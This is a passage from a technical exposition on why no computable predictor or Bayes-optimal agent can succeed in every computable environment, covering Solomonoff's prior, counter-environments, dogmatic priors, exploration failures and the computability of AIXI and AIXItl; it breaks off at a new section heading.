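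If the mixture need not be computable, it can give positive weight to every computable probability measure, because there are only countably many programs. Such a measure assigns a probability to every finite sequence x, equal to the sum of the probabilities of x0 and x1. If a computable measure generates the data, the mixture's predictions converge to the true probabilities with probability 1, by the theorem of Blackwell and Dubins.

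The mixture also competes well against every computable predictor on every sequence, including sequences that no program generates. If the measure behind a predictor has weight w, the mixture's probability for any sequence is at least w times the predictor's. The mixture's total log loss is therefore at most log₂(1/w) bits higher, or 20 bits when w = 2^(−20). Sterkenburg compares this guarantee to Hans Reichenbach's defence of induction. Reichenbach tried to prove only that induction succeeds whenever any method could.

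This mixture does as well as any computable predictor in the long run, but Putnam's argument implies that it is incomputable, since a computable mixture would have to include its own adversarial sequence.

### The escape of Solomonoff and Levin

Ray Solomonoff published his theory of prediction in 1964, independently of Putnam. According to its abstract, *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I* bases priors on the lengths of the inputs that make a universal Turing machine output a given sequence, and contains few rigorous results. Leonid Levin later supplied the mathematics.

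They enlarge the class of hypotheses until it contains its own mixture. As with functions on the integers, the list must then include programs that run forever. Levin's list for probabilities consists of *monotone machines*, which read a stream of input bits and write output bits that they can never erase. If the input bits are coin flips, each machine gives every finite sequence x a probability, which is the chance that its output begins with x.

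A monotone machine may stop writing at some point. Take a machine that copies its first input bit, then continues copying if that bit was 1 but loops forever if it was 0. Its output begins with 0 with probability 1/2 but never begins with 00 or 01, so the probabilities of those two continuations sum to 0. A function in which the probabilities of x0 and x1 may sum to less than that of x is called a *semimeasure*. Monotone machines generate exactly the lower semicomputable semimeasures.

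A program can list all monotone machines, so there is a universal one. It reads the code of some machine from the start of its input and then runs that machine on the rest. If the input bits are coin flips, a machine's code of length ℓ appears with probability 2^(−ℓ). The universal machine then generates a mixture of all lower semicomputable semimeasures, weighted by these probabilities. This mixture is Solomonoff's prior M. The universal machine is itself a monotone machine, so M is one of these semimeasures and has positive weight in its own mixture.

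M avoids the contradiction because no program can compute its adversarial sequence. To choose each bit, the program would have to decide whether M gives a 1 probability greater than 1/2. It can only compute estimates that may still change, so no estimate settles the choice. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*, use the same reasoning to prove that M is incomputable. If M were computable, its adversarial sequence would be too, so M would give that sequence a positive weight w. But w would have to be at most 2^(−n) for every n, which is impossible for a positive number.

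M also meets Putnam's first demand, and its errors are bounded. If a program of 1,000 bits prints a sequence, M gives every initial part of that sequence a probability of at least 2^(−1000). Each time M gives the correct next bit a probability of 1/2 or less, the probability of the sequence so far falls by at least half, so this can happen at most 1,000 times. The bound applies even to sequences that defeat computable predictors, because a program only slightly longer than the predictor can print the sequence that defeats it. Shane Legg later studied how complex such sequences have to be.

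### Why the escape fails for predictions

M(x) is the probability of a whole sequence, but a predictor needs the conditional probability of the next bit, M(x1)/M(x). For a computable measure, a program can compute both terms and divide them, but no program can approximate this ratio from below for M. Leike and Hutter first proved this, and Sterkenburg gives a shorter proof in his Theorem 6.

Suppose that a program could approximate the conditional probabilities from below. Such a program cannot show that a probability is at most 1/2, because its estimate might still rise. It can show that a probability is *more* than 1/2, because an estimate above 1/2 never falls back. The proof uses only this second ability:

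1. Consider the sequence 1, 11, 111 and so on, and run the approximations of M's probability for another 1 after each of these in parallel. Stop when one of the estimates exceeds 1/2. This must happen, because the sequence of all 1s is computable and M learns it.
2. Write down the 1s up to that point and add a 0.
3. Continue with more 1s, again running the approximations in parallel, until an estimate exceeds 1/2. This must also happen, since a sequence that consists of 1s after some point is computable too.
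4. Add another 0 and repeat forever.

The resulting sequence consists of 1s, with a 0 each time M's probability for another 1 has passed 1/2. The sequence is computable because every search ends. But M gives each of the infinitely many 0s a probability below 1/2. This is a contradiction, because on a computable sequence M can give the correct bit a probability of 1/2 or less only finitely often. So no program can approximate M's predictions from below.

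This failure may be less frequent than the one in the short proof, where the predictor gives at most 1/2 to every bit. Here, the stretches of 1s between the 0s could be very long, and the predictor might do well on most of them. Its total log loss still grows without limit, because each 0 adds more than 1.

The longer construction is close to Putnam's original one. His second demand was that, for any true computable hypothesis and any amount of past data, one could compute how many further confirming observations would bring the probability of the next one above 1/2. This is weaker than requiring the predictor to be fully computable. Sterkenburg points out that a predictor would satisfy it if a program could approximate its probabilities from below. Later writers replaced Putnam's demand with the simpler requirement of computability and gave the shorter proof.

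Leike and Hutter's own proof uses sequences in which every bit appears twice in a row, such as 00110011. An earlier theorem shows that for some infinite sequence of this kind, M's probability for the second bit of each pair does not converge to 1, even though that bit always equals the first. If M's conditional probabilities were lower semicomputable, one could build another lower semicomputable semimeasure that uses M's predictions for the first bit of each pair and gives probability 1 to the second bit being the same. M would have to give every sequence at least a fixed fraction of the probability that this semimeasure gives it. But on the theorem's sequence, M's probability divided by the semimeasure's is the product of M's probabilities for the second bits. This product falls to 0 because infinitely many of those probabilities stay below some fixed number less than 1, which contradicts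 the bound.

### Repeating the argument with a halting oracle

M's predictions are still limit-computable, but no limit-computable predictor does as well as all the others. The short proof extends to this larger class if the program that constructs the sequence has a *halting oracle*, an imaginary device that correctly determines whether any given program halts.

Hutter uses the fact that the limit-computable functions are exactly those that a program with a halting oracle can compute to any precision. To find the limit of a series of estimates to within ε, the program picks a step m and uses the oracle to check whether a search for two estimates from step m onward that differ by more than ε ever halts. If the search never halts, the estimate at step m is within ε of the limit. If it halts, the program tries a larger m, and it eventually succeeds because the estimates converge.

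The reverse also holds. A program without an oracle can simulate other programs and treat each one as running forever until it halts. Any calculation uses the oracle only finitely many times, so from some point on all the provisional answers are right, and the results converge.

For any limit-computable predictor, a program with a halting oracle can approximate the predictor's probabilities closely enough to choose, at every step, a bit to which the predictor assigns a probability at most slightly above 1/2. The resulting sequence is limit-computable, and the predictor never learns it. This also applies to M. It does not contradict M's guarantee, which covers only computable sources, but it means that M is not the best limit-computable predictor.

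A stronger oracle does not help either. A second device could answer halting questions about programs that use the first. It would allow stronger predictors, but a program with the same device could compute the sequences that defeat them. Repeating this step gives the levels of what logicians call the *arithmetical hierarchy*. At every level, the short proof covers predictors that a program with the relevant oracle can compute, and the longer proof covers those that it can only approximate from below. Sterkenburg concludes that no predictor is optimal among the predictors of its own level.

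Hutter had earlier classified the possible mixtures in a similar way. One function *dominates* another if it is always at least some fixed positive fraction of the other. A mixture dominates each of its hypotheses. The table below shows whether a measure or semimeasure of each type can dominate a whole class.

| Class to dominate | Computable | Lower semicomputable | Limit-computable |
|---|---|---|---|
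| All computable measures | No | Yes | Yes |
| All lower semicomputable semimeasures | No | Yes | Yes |
| All limit-computable measures | No | No | No |

Hutter gives the lower semicomputable semimeasures a special role because they are the largest class in the table that a program can cover even in the limit. He also mentions a larger such class that Jürgen Schmidhuber discovered, and proves that no largest one exists.

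### A universal predictor or a failed compromise

Proponents of Solomonoff's theory regard M as a universal predictor despite its incomputability. Putnam's argument partly supports them, since it proves that any predictor that detects every computable pattern must be incomputable. Solomonoff called his method a "gold standard" for induction systems, and the 2009 abstract reprinted in *Abstracts of Selected Publications* says that its incomputability "in no way inhibits its use for practical prediction". Leike and Hutter require only that an ideal model be limit-computable, so that ordinary programs can approach it, and M's predictions meet this requirement.

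Their results also provide a reason to keep the programs that stop writing, although these make M a semimeasure. If the contributions of all programs that produce only finitely many bits are removed, then for at least one universal machine the remaining function is not even limit-computable, so no ordinary program can produce approximations that converge to it.

Sterkenburg thinks that M meets neither of Putnam's demands satisfactorily. M is optimal among predictors that come from lower semicomputable semimeasures, but he sees no natural reason to regard these as all the possible prediction methods. Their predictions need not even be lower semicomputable, and M's are not. If the predictor need not be computable, the plain mixture of all computable measures already learns every computable pattern. It is also a true probability measure, and its assumption that a computable process generates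 the data is easier to interpret. Sterkenburg argues that one could say M "undershoots the one requirement and overshoots the other" just as well as one could defend it as the best available compromise between them.

His most practical objection is that anyone who uses M must at some point stop improving the estimate and announce a probability before the next bit arrives. If a program decides when to stop, the program and the estimates together form a computable predictor, which has an adversarial sequence and fails to learn some computable pattern. If no program can decide when to stop, the method is not practical after all.

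This objection seems decisive against the claim that M answers Putnam, who asked for a method that someone could in principle carry out. It does not undermine M as a theoretical standard, because the theorems about M's errors remain true. It also does not show that approximations to M predict badly. But the guarantee that M learns every computable pattern does not extend to any of these approximations, so their success depends on whether the data contain patterns they can detect.

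## Why a Bayes-optimal agent must give the environment zero prior weight

A Bayesian predictor gives zero weight to its own adversarial sequence because it assigns each bit of that sequence a probability of at most 1/2. This proof does not apply to an agent in its counter-environment, because the agent receives reward 0 at every step and may predict those zeros perfectly.

Suppose an agent can choose *up* or *down* and has a single hypothesis, that every action pays 0 forever. Every policy is Bayes-optimal under this hypothesis, including always choosing *up*. In the counter-environment for that policy, *up* pays 0 and *down* pays 1. The hypothesis is wrong only about *down*, which the agent never tries, so its forecast of 0 is correct at every step.

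Now suppose the agent gives the counter-environment a weight of 0.1. It expects 0 from always choosing *up* and 0.1 from always choosing *down*, so always choosing *up* is no longer Bayes-optimal. In a larger class of environments, the agent might still choose *up* because other hypotheses predict that *up* will soon be rewarded. But those predictions keep failing, so the agent cannot believe them forever.

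### The derivation

The derivation below starts from the definitions and does not follow a published proof step by step, though its ingredients are standard.

Let π be a deterministic Bayes-optimal policy for the mixture ξ. Let μ be its counter-environment, and suppose that μ has prior weight w > 0. When π acts in μ, the history hₜ consists of π's actions, each followed by a reward of 0. The argument needs one fact about mixtures, which appears in Hutter, in *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures*, and again in Leike's thesis. The value of any policy σ in the mixture is the average of its values in the separate environments, weighted by the posterior:

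V(σ, ξ, h) = Σ w(ν|h) V(σ, ν, h).

1. *Deviating from π is always worth at least w.* The counter-environment is deterministic and gives hₜ probability 1, so its posterior weight is w/ξ(hₜ). Since ξ(hₜ) is at most 1, this weight never falls below w. A policy that always takes a different action from π has value 1 in μ and at least 0 in every other environment. The best value in the mixture, V⋆(ξ, hₜ), is therefore at least w at every step.
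2. *The value of π in the mixture falls to 0.* Each history hₜ₊₁ extends hₜ, so ξ(hₜ) never rises. It also never falls below w, because μ alone contributes w to it. It therefore converges to some limit L ≥ w. After hₜ, the mixture's probability that π will receive nothing but zeros forever is L/ξ(hₜ), which tends to 1. Rewards are at most 1, so V(π, ξ, hₜ) is at most 1 − L/ξ(hₜ), which tends to 0.
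3. *Both cannot hold.* Since π is Bayes-optimal, V(π, ξ, hₜ) equals V⋆(ξ, hₜ). But a quantity that is always at least w cannot tend to 0. Hence w = 0.

The middle step follows directly from Leike's theorem that an agent's estimate of its own policy's value converges to the true value, which is 0 here. The theorem also covers probabilistic environments, where a history does not have probability 1 and the calculation above would need more care.

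The proof uses π's optimality only on the histories hₜ, which π itself produces, so it also applies to a policy that is only assumed to have the highest value at the start. If w is positive, the mixture gives every hₜ positive probability, and a policy that acted suboptimally after one of these histories would not have the highest value at the start.

If γ = 0.9 and w = 0.1, π cannot follow its plan for 1,305 steps without reward and still be Bayes-optimal. Rewards more than 29 steps ahead carry less than 0.05 of the total weight, so for π's expected value to be at least 0.1, ξ must assign a probability above 0.05 to some reward in the next 29 steps. Each time 29 steps pass without reward, ξ(hₜ) therefore falls to less than 0.95 of its previous value. After 45 such periods it would be below 0.1, which is impossible because μ alone contributes 0.1.

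### Adding the counter-environment changes the agent

A designer can choose a policy and give its counter-environment positive weight, but the resulting Bayes-optimal policy will be a different one. For example, suppose the prior gives weight 0.9 to an environment where *up* has reward 1 and *down* has reward 0, and weight 0.1 to the counter-environment for always choosing *up*, where the rewards are reversed. After one action, the agent knows which environment it is in. With γ = 0.9, starting with *up* and then choosing the better action has value 0.9 · 1 + 0.1 · 0.9 = 0.99, while starting with *down* has value 0.1 · 1 + 0.9 · 0.9 = 0.91. The Bayes-optimal policy therefore starts with *up* and switches permanently to *down* if the first reward is 0.

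In the counter-environment for always choosing *up*, this new policy loses reward at only one step. But the new policy has its own counter-environment, which gives reward 0 for *up* at step 1 and 0 for *down* at step 2. Neither hypothesis allows that history, so the new counter-environment is not in the class.

The calculation with 29-step periods extends to any Bayes-optimal agent in the counter-environment of a *different* policy. With γ = 0.9 and a prior weight of 0.1 on that environment, the agent can go through at most 44 separate 29-step periods without reward in its whole life, because each one shrinks the mixture's probability of the history by the same factor and the other steps never raise it. A Bayesian agent can thus include the counter-environments of many other policies in its mixture, though not that of its own policy, and avoid lasting failure in all of them.

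### Why no computable policy is Bayes-optimal for a broad prior

The derivation did not depend on π being computable, so a Bayes-optimal policy gives its counter-environment zero prior weight whether or not either is computable.

Suppose a prior gives positive weight to every computable environment. If a computable policy were Bayes-optimal for that prior, its counter-environment would be computable and so have positive weight, which contradicts the derivation that this weight must be zero. Such a prior therefore has no computable Bayes-optimal policy, however it distributes the weights. Leike and Hutter (2015) state the same conclusion for every mixture over AIXI's hypothesis class in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, and base it on their proof that AIXI is incomputable.

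When the policy is incomputable, we can use the derivation to learn about the counter-environment instead. For example, AIXI gives positive weight to every lower semicomputable environment, but its own counter-environment must have weight 0, so that environment is not lower semicomputable.

The conclusion requires an agent that always values future rewards. Leike and Hutter show that it fails for an agent with a fixed lifetime of m steps. Their *indifference prior* is easiest to describe for two actions. The environment tosses m coins in advance and swaps the agent's two actions at each step whose coin lands heads. Whatever the agent does, the action that takes effect is equally likely to be either one. Every policy, including every computable one, therefore has the same value over the m steps and is Bayes-optimal. The prior still gives positive weight to every environment in AIXI's class.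 Leike and Hutter regard it as unnatural, partly because it depends on m and would no longer make all policies equally good if the agent lived longer.

The derivation fails here because it relies on ξ(hₜ) approaching its limit. If the agent's lifetime ends first, hypotheses that predict rewards for π's actions can keep enough weight throughout for those actions to remain Bayes-optimal.

### If following π pays something

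The counter-environment so far gives a reward of 0 for π's action. Suppose it instead gives a reward of c for π's action and 1 for any other, where c is between 0 and 1. The same argument then limits this environment's prior weight but does not force it to be 0.

The policy π receives c at every step. The environment's posterior weight is again w/ξ(hₜ), which never falls, and a policy that always deviates from π is worth at least this weight. The mixture's probability that the reward will be c forever tends to 1, so the value of π in the mixture tends to c. If the posterior weight ever exceeded c, it would stay above c while the value of π approached c, so deviating would eventually be better and π would not be optimal. The posterior weight, and therefore the prior weight, is at most c. When c = 0, the prior weight must be 0, which is the earlier result.

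An agent can thus give substantial weight to an environment that pays more for every action it does not take. Let c = 1/2, and let π be the policy of always choosing *up*. The agent considers two environments:

- The counter-environment, with weight 0.4, pays 1/2 for *up* and 1 for *down*.
- A trap, with weight 0.6, pays 1/2 until the first time the agent chooses *down*, and 0 from that step on.

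| Plan | Value in the counter-environment | Value in the trap | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always *up* | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0.5 |
| Always *down* | 1 | 0 | 0.4 |

The agent chooses *up*. Waiting before trying *down* does not help, since any such plan is worth between 0.4 and 0.5. Both environments give a reward of 1/2 for *up*, so the reward does not distinguish them and the weights stay at 0.4 and 0.6. The agent therefore faces the same choice at every later step and always chooses *up*.

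Suppose the counter-environment is the true one. The agent earns 1/2 at every step when it could earn 1, so it fails even the weak standard of asymptotic optimality. Its prior has a large grain of truth and it predicts every reward correctly, but it never learns that *down* is better. More generally, for any w below c, an agent with weight w on the counter-environment and 1 − w on a trap that pays c will stay with *up*, because c is more than w. Therefore, c is the lowest upper bound on the weight that one could prove in general.

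Always choosing *up* is optimal on the histories that this policy produces, but not on all histories. If the agent chose *down* and received 1, it would know that it was not in the trap, and returning to *up* would be a mistake. This doesn't affect the agent's behavior, because it never reaches such a history. If the counter-environment is changed to give reward 1 for every action after the first *down*, always choosing *up* is optimal after every history, and the values in the table stay the same.

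Under the agent's prior, staying with *up* is the right decision, because trying *down* carries a 60 per cent chance of losing everything. Genewein and colleagues similarly say that no agent has a higher expected reward than AIXI under AIXI's prior, but that AIXI does not earn the most in every individual environment. Asymptotic optimality instead requires the agent to succeed in each environment separately, however little prior weight the agent gives it.

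### Priors that freeze an agent's behaviour

The agent in this example keeps to one policy because any deviation would trigger the trap. Leike and Hutter build the same penalty for deviating into a prior over AIXI's entire class of environments. They call it the *dogmatic prior* and can construct one for any computable policy π.

The construction starts from an ordinary mixture ξ over the class. It adds an environment ν that gives the same observations and rewards as ξ while the agent follows π, and a reward of 0 forever after the first deviation. The new mixture is

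ξ′ = ½ν + (ε/2)ξ,

where ε is a small positive number. The weights add up to less than 1, which this kind of prior allows. Every environment that had positive weight in ξ still has positive weight in ξ′.

As long as the agent follows π, ν and ξ make identical predictions, so their posterior weights stay at 1/(1 + ε) for ν and ε/(1 + ε) for ξ. With ε = 0.01, these are about 99 and 1 per cent. An action that departs from π earns nothing in ν and at most 1 in ξ, so its expected value is below 0.01. The Bayes-optimal agent therefore follows π whenever the value of π in ξ is above 0.01.

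Such an agent can perform very badly at simple tasks. In one of Leike and Hutter's examples, the agent receives a reward of 1 for each bit it predicts correctly, and the policy gets only every third bit right. An agent with the dogmatic prior for this policy receives an average reward of 1/3 per bit, whereas random guessing would give it 1/2. In a bandit problem, the agent can get stuck on any arm that has a positive expected reward.

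Leike's thesis extends the construction to classes that do not contain their own mixture. It moves most of each environment's weight to a copy that behaves the same until the agent departs from π and then gives reward 0 forever, rather than adding a single environment.

The threat no longer deters the agent if π earns nothing. In π's original counter-environment, where c = 0, the agent's estimate of π's value falls below ε, and the agent eventually deviates from π. It must, because the prior covers all computable environments, including this one, and the derivation rules out following π there forever. But the agent may deviate very late. Leike and Hutter prove that, for any computable π and any ε > 0, some prior over AIXI's class produces an agent whose starting value is within ε of π's value in *every* environment. This agent follows π for so many steps that discounting makes the rest of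 its life almost worthless. In π's counter-environment, its starting value is also below ε, even though it gives that environment positive weight and will eventually deviate from π.

Such priors are hard to exclude as too contrived. AIXI's prior depends on the choice of universal machine, since a program's length depends on the machine that runs it. A natural requirement is that each machine can simulate the other with a short extra program. But simulating the ordinary machine on the dogmatic one takes only about −log₂ ε extra bits, or 7 bits when ε = 0.01. Simulating the dogmatic machine on the ordinary one requires a description of π and ε, which is also short if both are simple. Leike and Hutter add that such a requirement only moves the problem to the choice of the reference machine.

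### Agents that stop exploring under any prior

The dogmatic prior is a deliberately bad choice, but a milder form of the problem affects every prior. Hutter conjectured in a 2004 book that AIXI meets the weak standard in all computable probabilistic environments. Orseau refuted this in *Optimality Issues of Universal Greedy Agents with Static Priors* (2010) and extended the result to any fixed prior. Lattimore and Hutter call the finding somewhat surprising, because researchers normally assume that Bayesian agents balance exploration and exploitation in a principled way.

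Leike's version of the proof uses a contradiction similar to the one for the counter-environment. It uses an environment E with two actions, *stay* and *explore*. *Stay* gives a reward of 1/2, while *explore* starts a detour that gives a reward of 0 and then leads back to the same choice. A detour that starts at step t is long enough that rewards after its end have at most 1/t of the total weight.

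Suppose a Bayes-optimal agent takes infinitely many detours in E. At the start of a detour at step t, the true value of its policy is at most 1/t. The agent's estimate of its own value converges to the true value, so its estimates at the start of each detour tend to 0. But E is deterministic, so E's posterior weight never falls below its prior weight w. Always choosing *stay* is worth 1/2 in E, so the agent's estimate of the value of always choosing *stay* is at least w/2. A Bayes-optimal agent's estimate for its own policy must be at least as high, so it cannot tend to 0, and the agent can take only finitely many detours.

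Let T be a step after the agent's last detour. A second environment is identical to E until T, but from then on *explore* always gives a reward of 1. The agent never discovers the change and receives 1/2 forever while 1 is available, so the average gap tends to 1/2 and the agent fails the weak standard. Orseau uses the term *good enough effect* for the way the agent eventually decides that its current strategy is good enough and that further exploration is not worthwhile.

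Like the changed environment in Lattimore and Hutter's proof about the strong standard, the second environment is computable even if the agent is not, so any prior that covers all computable environments gives it positive weight. The argument therefore applies to AIXI, even though AIXI's counter-environment lies outside its hypothesis class.

### When Bayes-optimal agents do succeed

Hutter's self-optimizing theorem gives a condition under which a Bayes-optimal agent learns to act optimally. If some sequence of policies comes arbitrarily close to the best attainable value in every environment of a class, the Bayes-optimal policy does too.

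The proof compares shortfalls, where a policy's shortfall in an environment is the gap between its value and the best attainable value there. The Bayes-optimal policy has the smallest average shortfall under the prior. The true environment μ contributes w(μ) times the policy's shortfall in μ to this average. If some policy has an average shortfall of 0.01 and μ has weight 0.1, the Bayes-optimal policy's average is at most 0.01, so its shortfall in μ is at most 0.01/0.1 = 0.1. If the average shortfall of the other policies tends to 0, so does the Bayes-optimal policy's shortfall in μ. In the discounted setting, the same calculation uses posterior weights, and Hutter shows that the posterior weight of the true environment does not fall to 0.

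The self-optimizing theorem is consistent with Orseau's because it requires policies that perform well from the histories that the *Bayes-optimal agent* produces. Lattimore and Hutter's incomputable policy meets the weak standard in all deterministic computable environments, but it performs well after its own exploration, and only on average over time. Its existence therefore doesn't imply that the Bayes-optimal policy meets the standard too. Leike says that the original statement of the theorem in Hutter's book caused great confusion because it did not specify which histories it covered. Hutter's paper says that one usually has to prove the condition for all action histories, since those of the Bayes-optimal agent are hard to characterize.

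The example with weights 0.4 and 0.6 does not satisfy this condition, because no policy does nearly as well as possible in both the trap and the counter-environment. After any number of *up* actions, a policy that soon tries *down* loses almost everything in the trap, and a policy that stays with *up* loses half of the attainable value in the counter-environment.

Hutter's main positive example is the class of *ergodic Markov decision processes*. In a Markov decision process, the next observation depends only on the latest observation and action. The process is ergodic if some policy visits every state infinitely often with probability 1, so the agent can always recover from a mistake. An agent with a lifetime of m steps can act at random for about m^(2/3) steps, estimate how the environment works, and then follow the best policy for its estimates. If m is a million, the random phase takes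 about 10,000 steps, or 1 per cent of the agent's life. The error in its estimates is also around 1 per cent, up to constants that depend on the environment. Since this policy comes close to the best average reward, the Bayes-optimal policy must too.

For an agent with an unlimited lifetime, the theorem requires a discount function that makes the agent look further and further ahead, such as one that weights step k in proportion to 1/k². The share of future reward that the agent gives up by exploring again then shrinks toward zero. Under geometric discounting, that share stays about the same, and Leike notes that a dogmatic prior can then trap a Bayesian agent even in this class.

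### What more exploration can and cannot fix

Orseau's agent fails because it stops exploring, so one remedy is to make it explore more. BayesExp, which Tor Lattimore proposed in 2013, normally follows the Bayes-optimal policy. When the information it expects to gain exceeds a threshold, it explores instead, for as many steps as matter under its discounting. The threshold falls over time, so the agent eventually carries out worthwhile experiments. BayesExp meets the weak standard in all computable environments, whatever its prior, if its horizon does not grow too quickly.

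Kim and Lee apply a similar remedy to Self-AIXI, a variant of AIXI that predicts the value of its own actions. They say that an earlier attempt to prove its asymptotic optimality relied on unjustified assumptions. They add occasional random actions and prove that the gap to the best value eventually becomes small. The size of the remaining gap depends on how often the agent explores.

Exploration does not help a deterministic computable agent in its original counter-environment. The exploration schedule is part of the agent's program, so the counter-environment runs that too and gives every exploratory action a reward of 0. A deterministic version of BayesExp therefore cannot be computable. An agent can explore constantly and still fail in its original counter-environment. If it is Bayes-optimal, it fails because the true environment is missing from its hypothesis class.

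In the counter-environment that pays 1/2, by contrast, the Bayes-optimal agent can have the true environment in its class, and a single experiment would reveal the better action. The agent fails because the experiment does not seem worth the risk, which is also why Orseau's agent and an agent with a dogmatic prior fail.

That judgement may be reasonable. Leike and Hutter point out that BayesExp has to take actions that it knows are very likely to lose it a great deal of reward. In the example with the trap, any agent that is sure to succeed in the counter-environment must at some point choose *down*. By the agent's prior, it then has a 60 per cent chance of earning nothing for the rest of its life, and both standards of asymptotic optimality would still count it as optimal from that point on.

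## AIXI and its computable approximations

AIXI's own counter-environment is not computable and lies outside AIXI's hypothesis class, which means AIXI gives it zero weight. It therefore does not count against AIXI in the class of environments Hutter designed it for. AIXI can still do badly in that class by exploring too little, as Orseau's example shows, but that is a different failure. Counter-environments become a problem for computable approximations of AIXI.

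### How far AIXI is from being computable

Leike and Hutter classify versions of AIXI by how many halting oracles from the arithmetical hierarchy a program would need to compute them. A policy is limit-computable if one oracle is enough. The table shows how many are enough for AIXI and for an *ε-optimal* version, whose value in the mixture is always within ε of the best possible.

| Version of AIXI | Optimal | ε-optimal |
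|---|---|---|
| Fixed lifetime | 2 | 1 |
| Discounted rewards, original definition of value | 3 | 2 |
| Discounted rewards, revised definition of value | 2 | 1 |

These are upper bounds, but Leike and Hutter prove that optimal AIXI is never computable, whichever universal machine defines its prior. When the lifetime is fixed, this means no single program computes AIXI's policy for every lifetime.

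Optimal AIXI needs an extra oracle because of ties. Suppose *up* and *down* both have a value of exactly 0.6, and a program's estimates of the two values converge to 0.6 but alternate in which is slightly higher. The action that looks better then keeps switching forever. With one oracle, a program can compute both values to any precision, but no finite precision shows that they are equal. An ε-optimal agent doesn't need to detect ties, because either action is good enough when the values are very close. It computes each value to within a small tolerance and takes the action with the higher result. An ordinary program can imitate this by using provisional answers in place of the oracle's. Its choice of action eventually stops changing, but the program cannot determine when.

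The original definition of value needs another oracle because it counts only the rewards in futures that continue forever, and some lower semicomputable environments end. In Leike and Hutter's example, one action gives a reward of 1 and then the environment ends. The other gives a tiny reward, and the environment continues forever with no further reward. Under the original definition, AIXI takes the tiny reward. The revised definition counts every reward the agent receives. Rewards are never negative, so looking further ahead can only raise the total, and a program can approximate the total from below. Dividing by the probability of the history so far, which a program can also approximate from below, gives a limit-computable value.

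### Every stopping rule produces a computable agent

A program that keeps revising its choice must at some point act. Let A(h, k) be its choice after k stages of calculation on history h, and let s(h) be the stage at which it stops. The rule s might always stop after a million stages, or wait until the choice has stayed the same for a million stages. The agent then follows the policy

π(h) = A(h, s(h)).

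If s is computable, π halts on every history and has a computable counter-environment in which it earns 0. This is the agent version of Sterkenburg's objection to predictors that must output a probability before the next bit arrives. A better approximation or a longer running time produces a different π, which earns 0 in its own counter-environment.

AIXI does better in that environment, which we call μ. Because μ is computable, it has positive weight w in AIXI's prior, roughly 2^(−1000) if its shortest program is 1,000 bits long. As in the derivation of the zero weight, always departing from π is worth at least w in the mixture. AIXI's best plan is worth at least as much, and AIXI's estimate of its own value converges to the true value, so in the long run AIXI's value in μ is at least w.

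This guarantee is positive but has no practical use. With γ = 0.9 and w = 2^(−1000), it allows about 1,400 · 2^1000 periods without reward, each about 6,600 steps long, where the same calculation earlier gave 44 periods. An ε-optimal agent has a guarantee of only w − ε, which is negative if ε is 0.01. But Leike and Hutter point out that ε can shrink to 0 over time at any computable rate without making the policy harder to compute. The long-run guarantee is then w again.

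The contrast is greater in the environment that Leike and Hutter use to prove AIXI incomputable. The reward there is 0 until the agent first departs from π, and 1 at every step from then on. AIXI cannot follow π forever, because its value would then be 0, which is less than w. It therefore departs at some step and receives the full reward from then on. The approximation always follows π, so its reward is 0 at every step.

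### What exact planning costs

A designer could instead restrict the hypotheses to fast programs and plan exactly. Hutter's *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (2007) describes a mixture over all environments whose programs have at most l bits and run for at most t steps. To plan several rounds ahead, the agent must evaluate every possible sequence of actions and percepts (each an observation together with a reward) under every hypothesis.

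Suppose there are 1,000 hypotheses, each of which takes 10^6 steps to evaluate on one possible future. The agent has two actions, receives one of two percepts, and plans 10 rounds ahead. Each round has four possible outcomes, so there are 4^10 futures, or about a million. The total is

1,000 · 10^6 · 4^10 ≈ 10^15 steps per decision.

The obvious program for the counter-environment runs this planner in every round, so it exceeds the limit of 10^6 steps by a factor of a billion. A faster program might still produce the same rewards within the limit.

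If the agent plans exactly, none of its 1,000 hypotheses can be equivalent to the counter-environment. The earlier derivation covers agents that discount an endless future, but a similar argument works for an agent that looks 10 rounds ahead in every round. Suppose the counter-environment had weight 1/1000. After each round, the agent's planning window gains a new round at the far end. A plan that departs from the agent's policy in that new round gains at least 1/1000 in expected reward. The round that leaves the window gives a reward of 0, and the mixture increasingly predicts this, so the agent loses almost nothing. The best expected total for the window would therefore keep rising and exceed 10 after about 80,000 rounds, which is impossible because 10 rounds can give a total reward of at most 10.

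*Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* rejects the design for a more practical reason. The design's guarantee compares it with agents that plan by brute force, and a brute-force chess player with a reasonable time limit plays very badly.

### AIXItl and programs that prove their claims

Hutter's better-known design, AIXItl, applies the limits to *policies* instead of environments. Its candidates are programs that propose an action in each round and claim how much reward they expect to earn. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* describes the algorithm in detail. In outline, it works as follows:

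1. Go through every string of a fixed length P and keep those that are valid proofs that some program never claims more than its true expected reward.
2. Discard any of these programs that are longer than l bits.
3. In each round, run every remaining program for up to t steps. If a program runs out of time, set its claim to 0.
4. Take the action proposed by the program with the highest claim.

The expected reward here is taken under AIXI's full mixture, which no program can compute. A proof can still establish a lower bound on the expected reward, because a program can approximate the relevant sums from below, stop after a fixed time, and report the value reached by then.

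AIXItl's counter-environment would do the proof search once and then run all the candidates in every round. Ignoring constant factors, the search takes P² · 2^P steps and each round takes 2^l · t. With l = 20 and t = 1,000, a round takes about a billion steps. With P = 100, which is far too short for a useful proof, the search takes about 10^34 steps.

However, this environment is in the class. AIXI's mixture does not penalize slow programs, and the program for this environment is short. It consists of AIXItl's fixed code, the three limits and a comparison, and the limits add only about as many bits as it takes to write them down. The counter-environment therefore has positive weight w in the same mixture that AIXItl uses to evaluate its candidates. On AIXItl's own history, a policy that always takes a different action from AIXItl has a value of at least w in the mixture, while AIXItl's own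 value tends to 0. AIXItl fails because of an error in planning, even though its mixture includes the true environment.

AIXItl misses the better policy because its search is limited. The obvious program for choosing a different action from AIXItl's must first compute AIXItl's action, which takes about 2^l · t steps when the limit is t. Raising t doesn't help, because the program's running time grows by the same factor. A faster program might exist, but it would also need a short enough proof and a high enough claimed value.

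Hutter proves that AIXItl matches or beats every program that satisfies the limits, but only in claimed value. He notes that the winning program can change from round to round, and the new winner may not continue the old one's plan, just as a chess player may find it hard to take over someone else's game. Every winner could truthfully claim a high value for a plan that AIXItl then abandons, so true claims do not guarantee any reward.

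Hutter also did not expect to find an agent that runs within time t and matches every other agent with the same limit. He compares this to the fact that no computable measure is universal for the computable measures. AIXItl avoids the problem by taking 2^l times as long as the programs it competes with.

### Context trees and sampled plans

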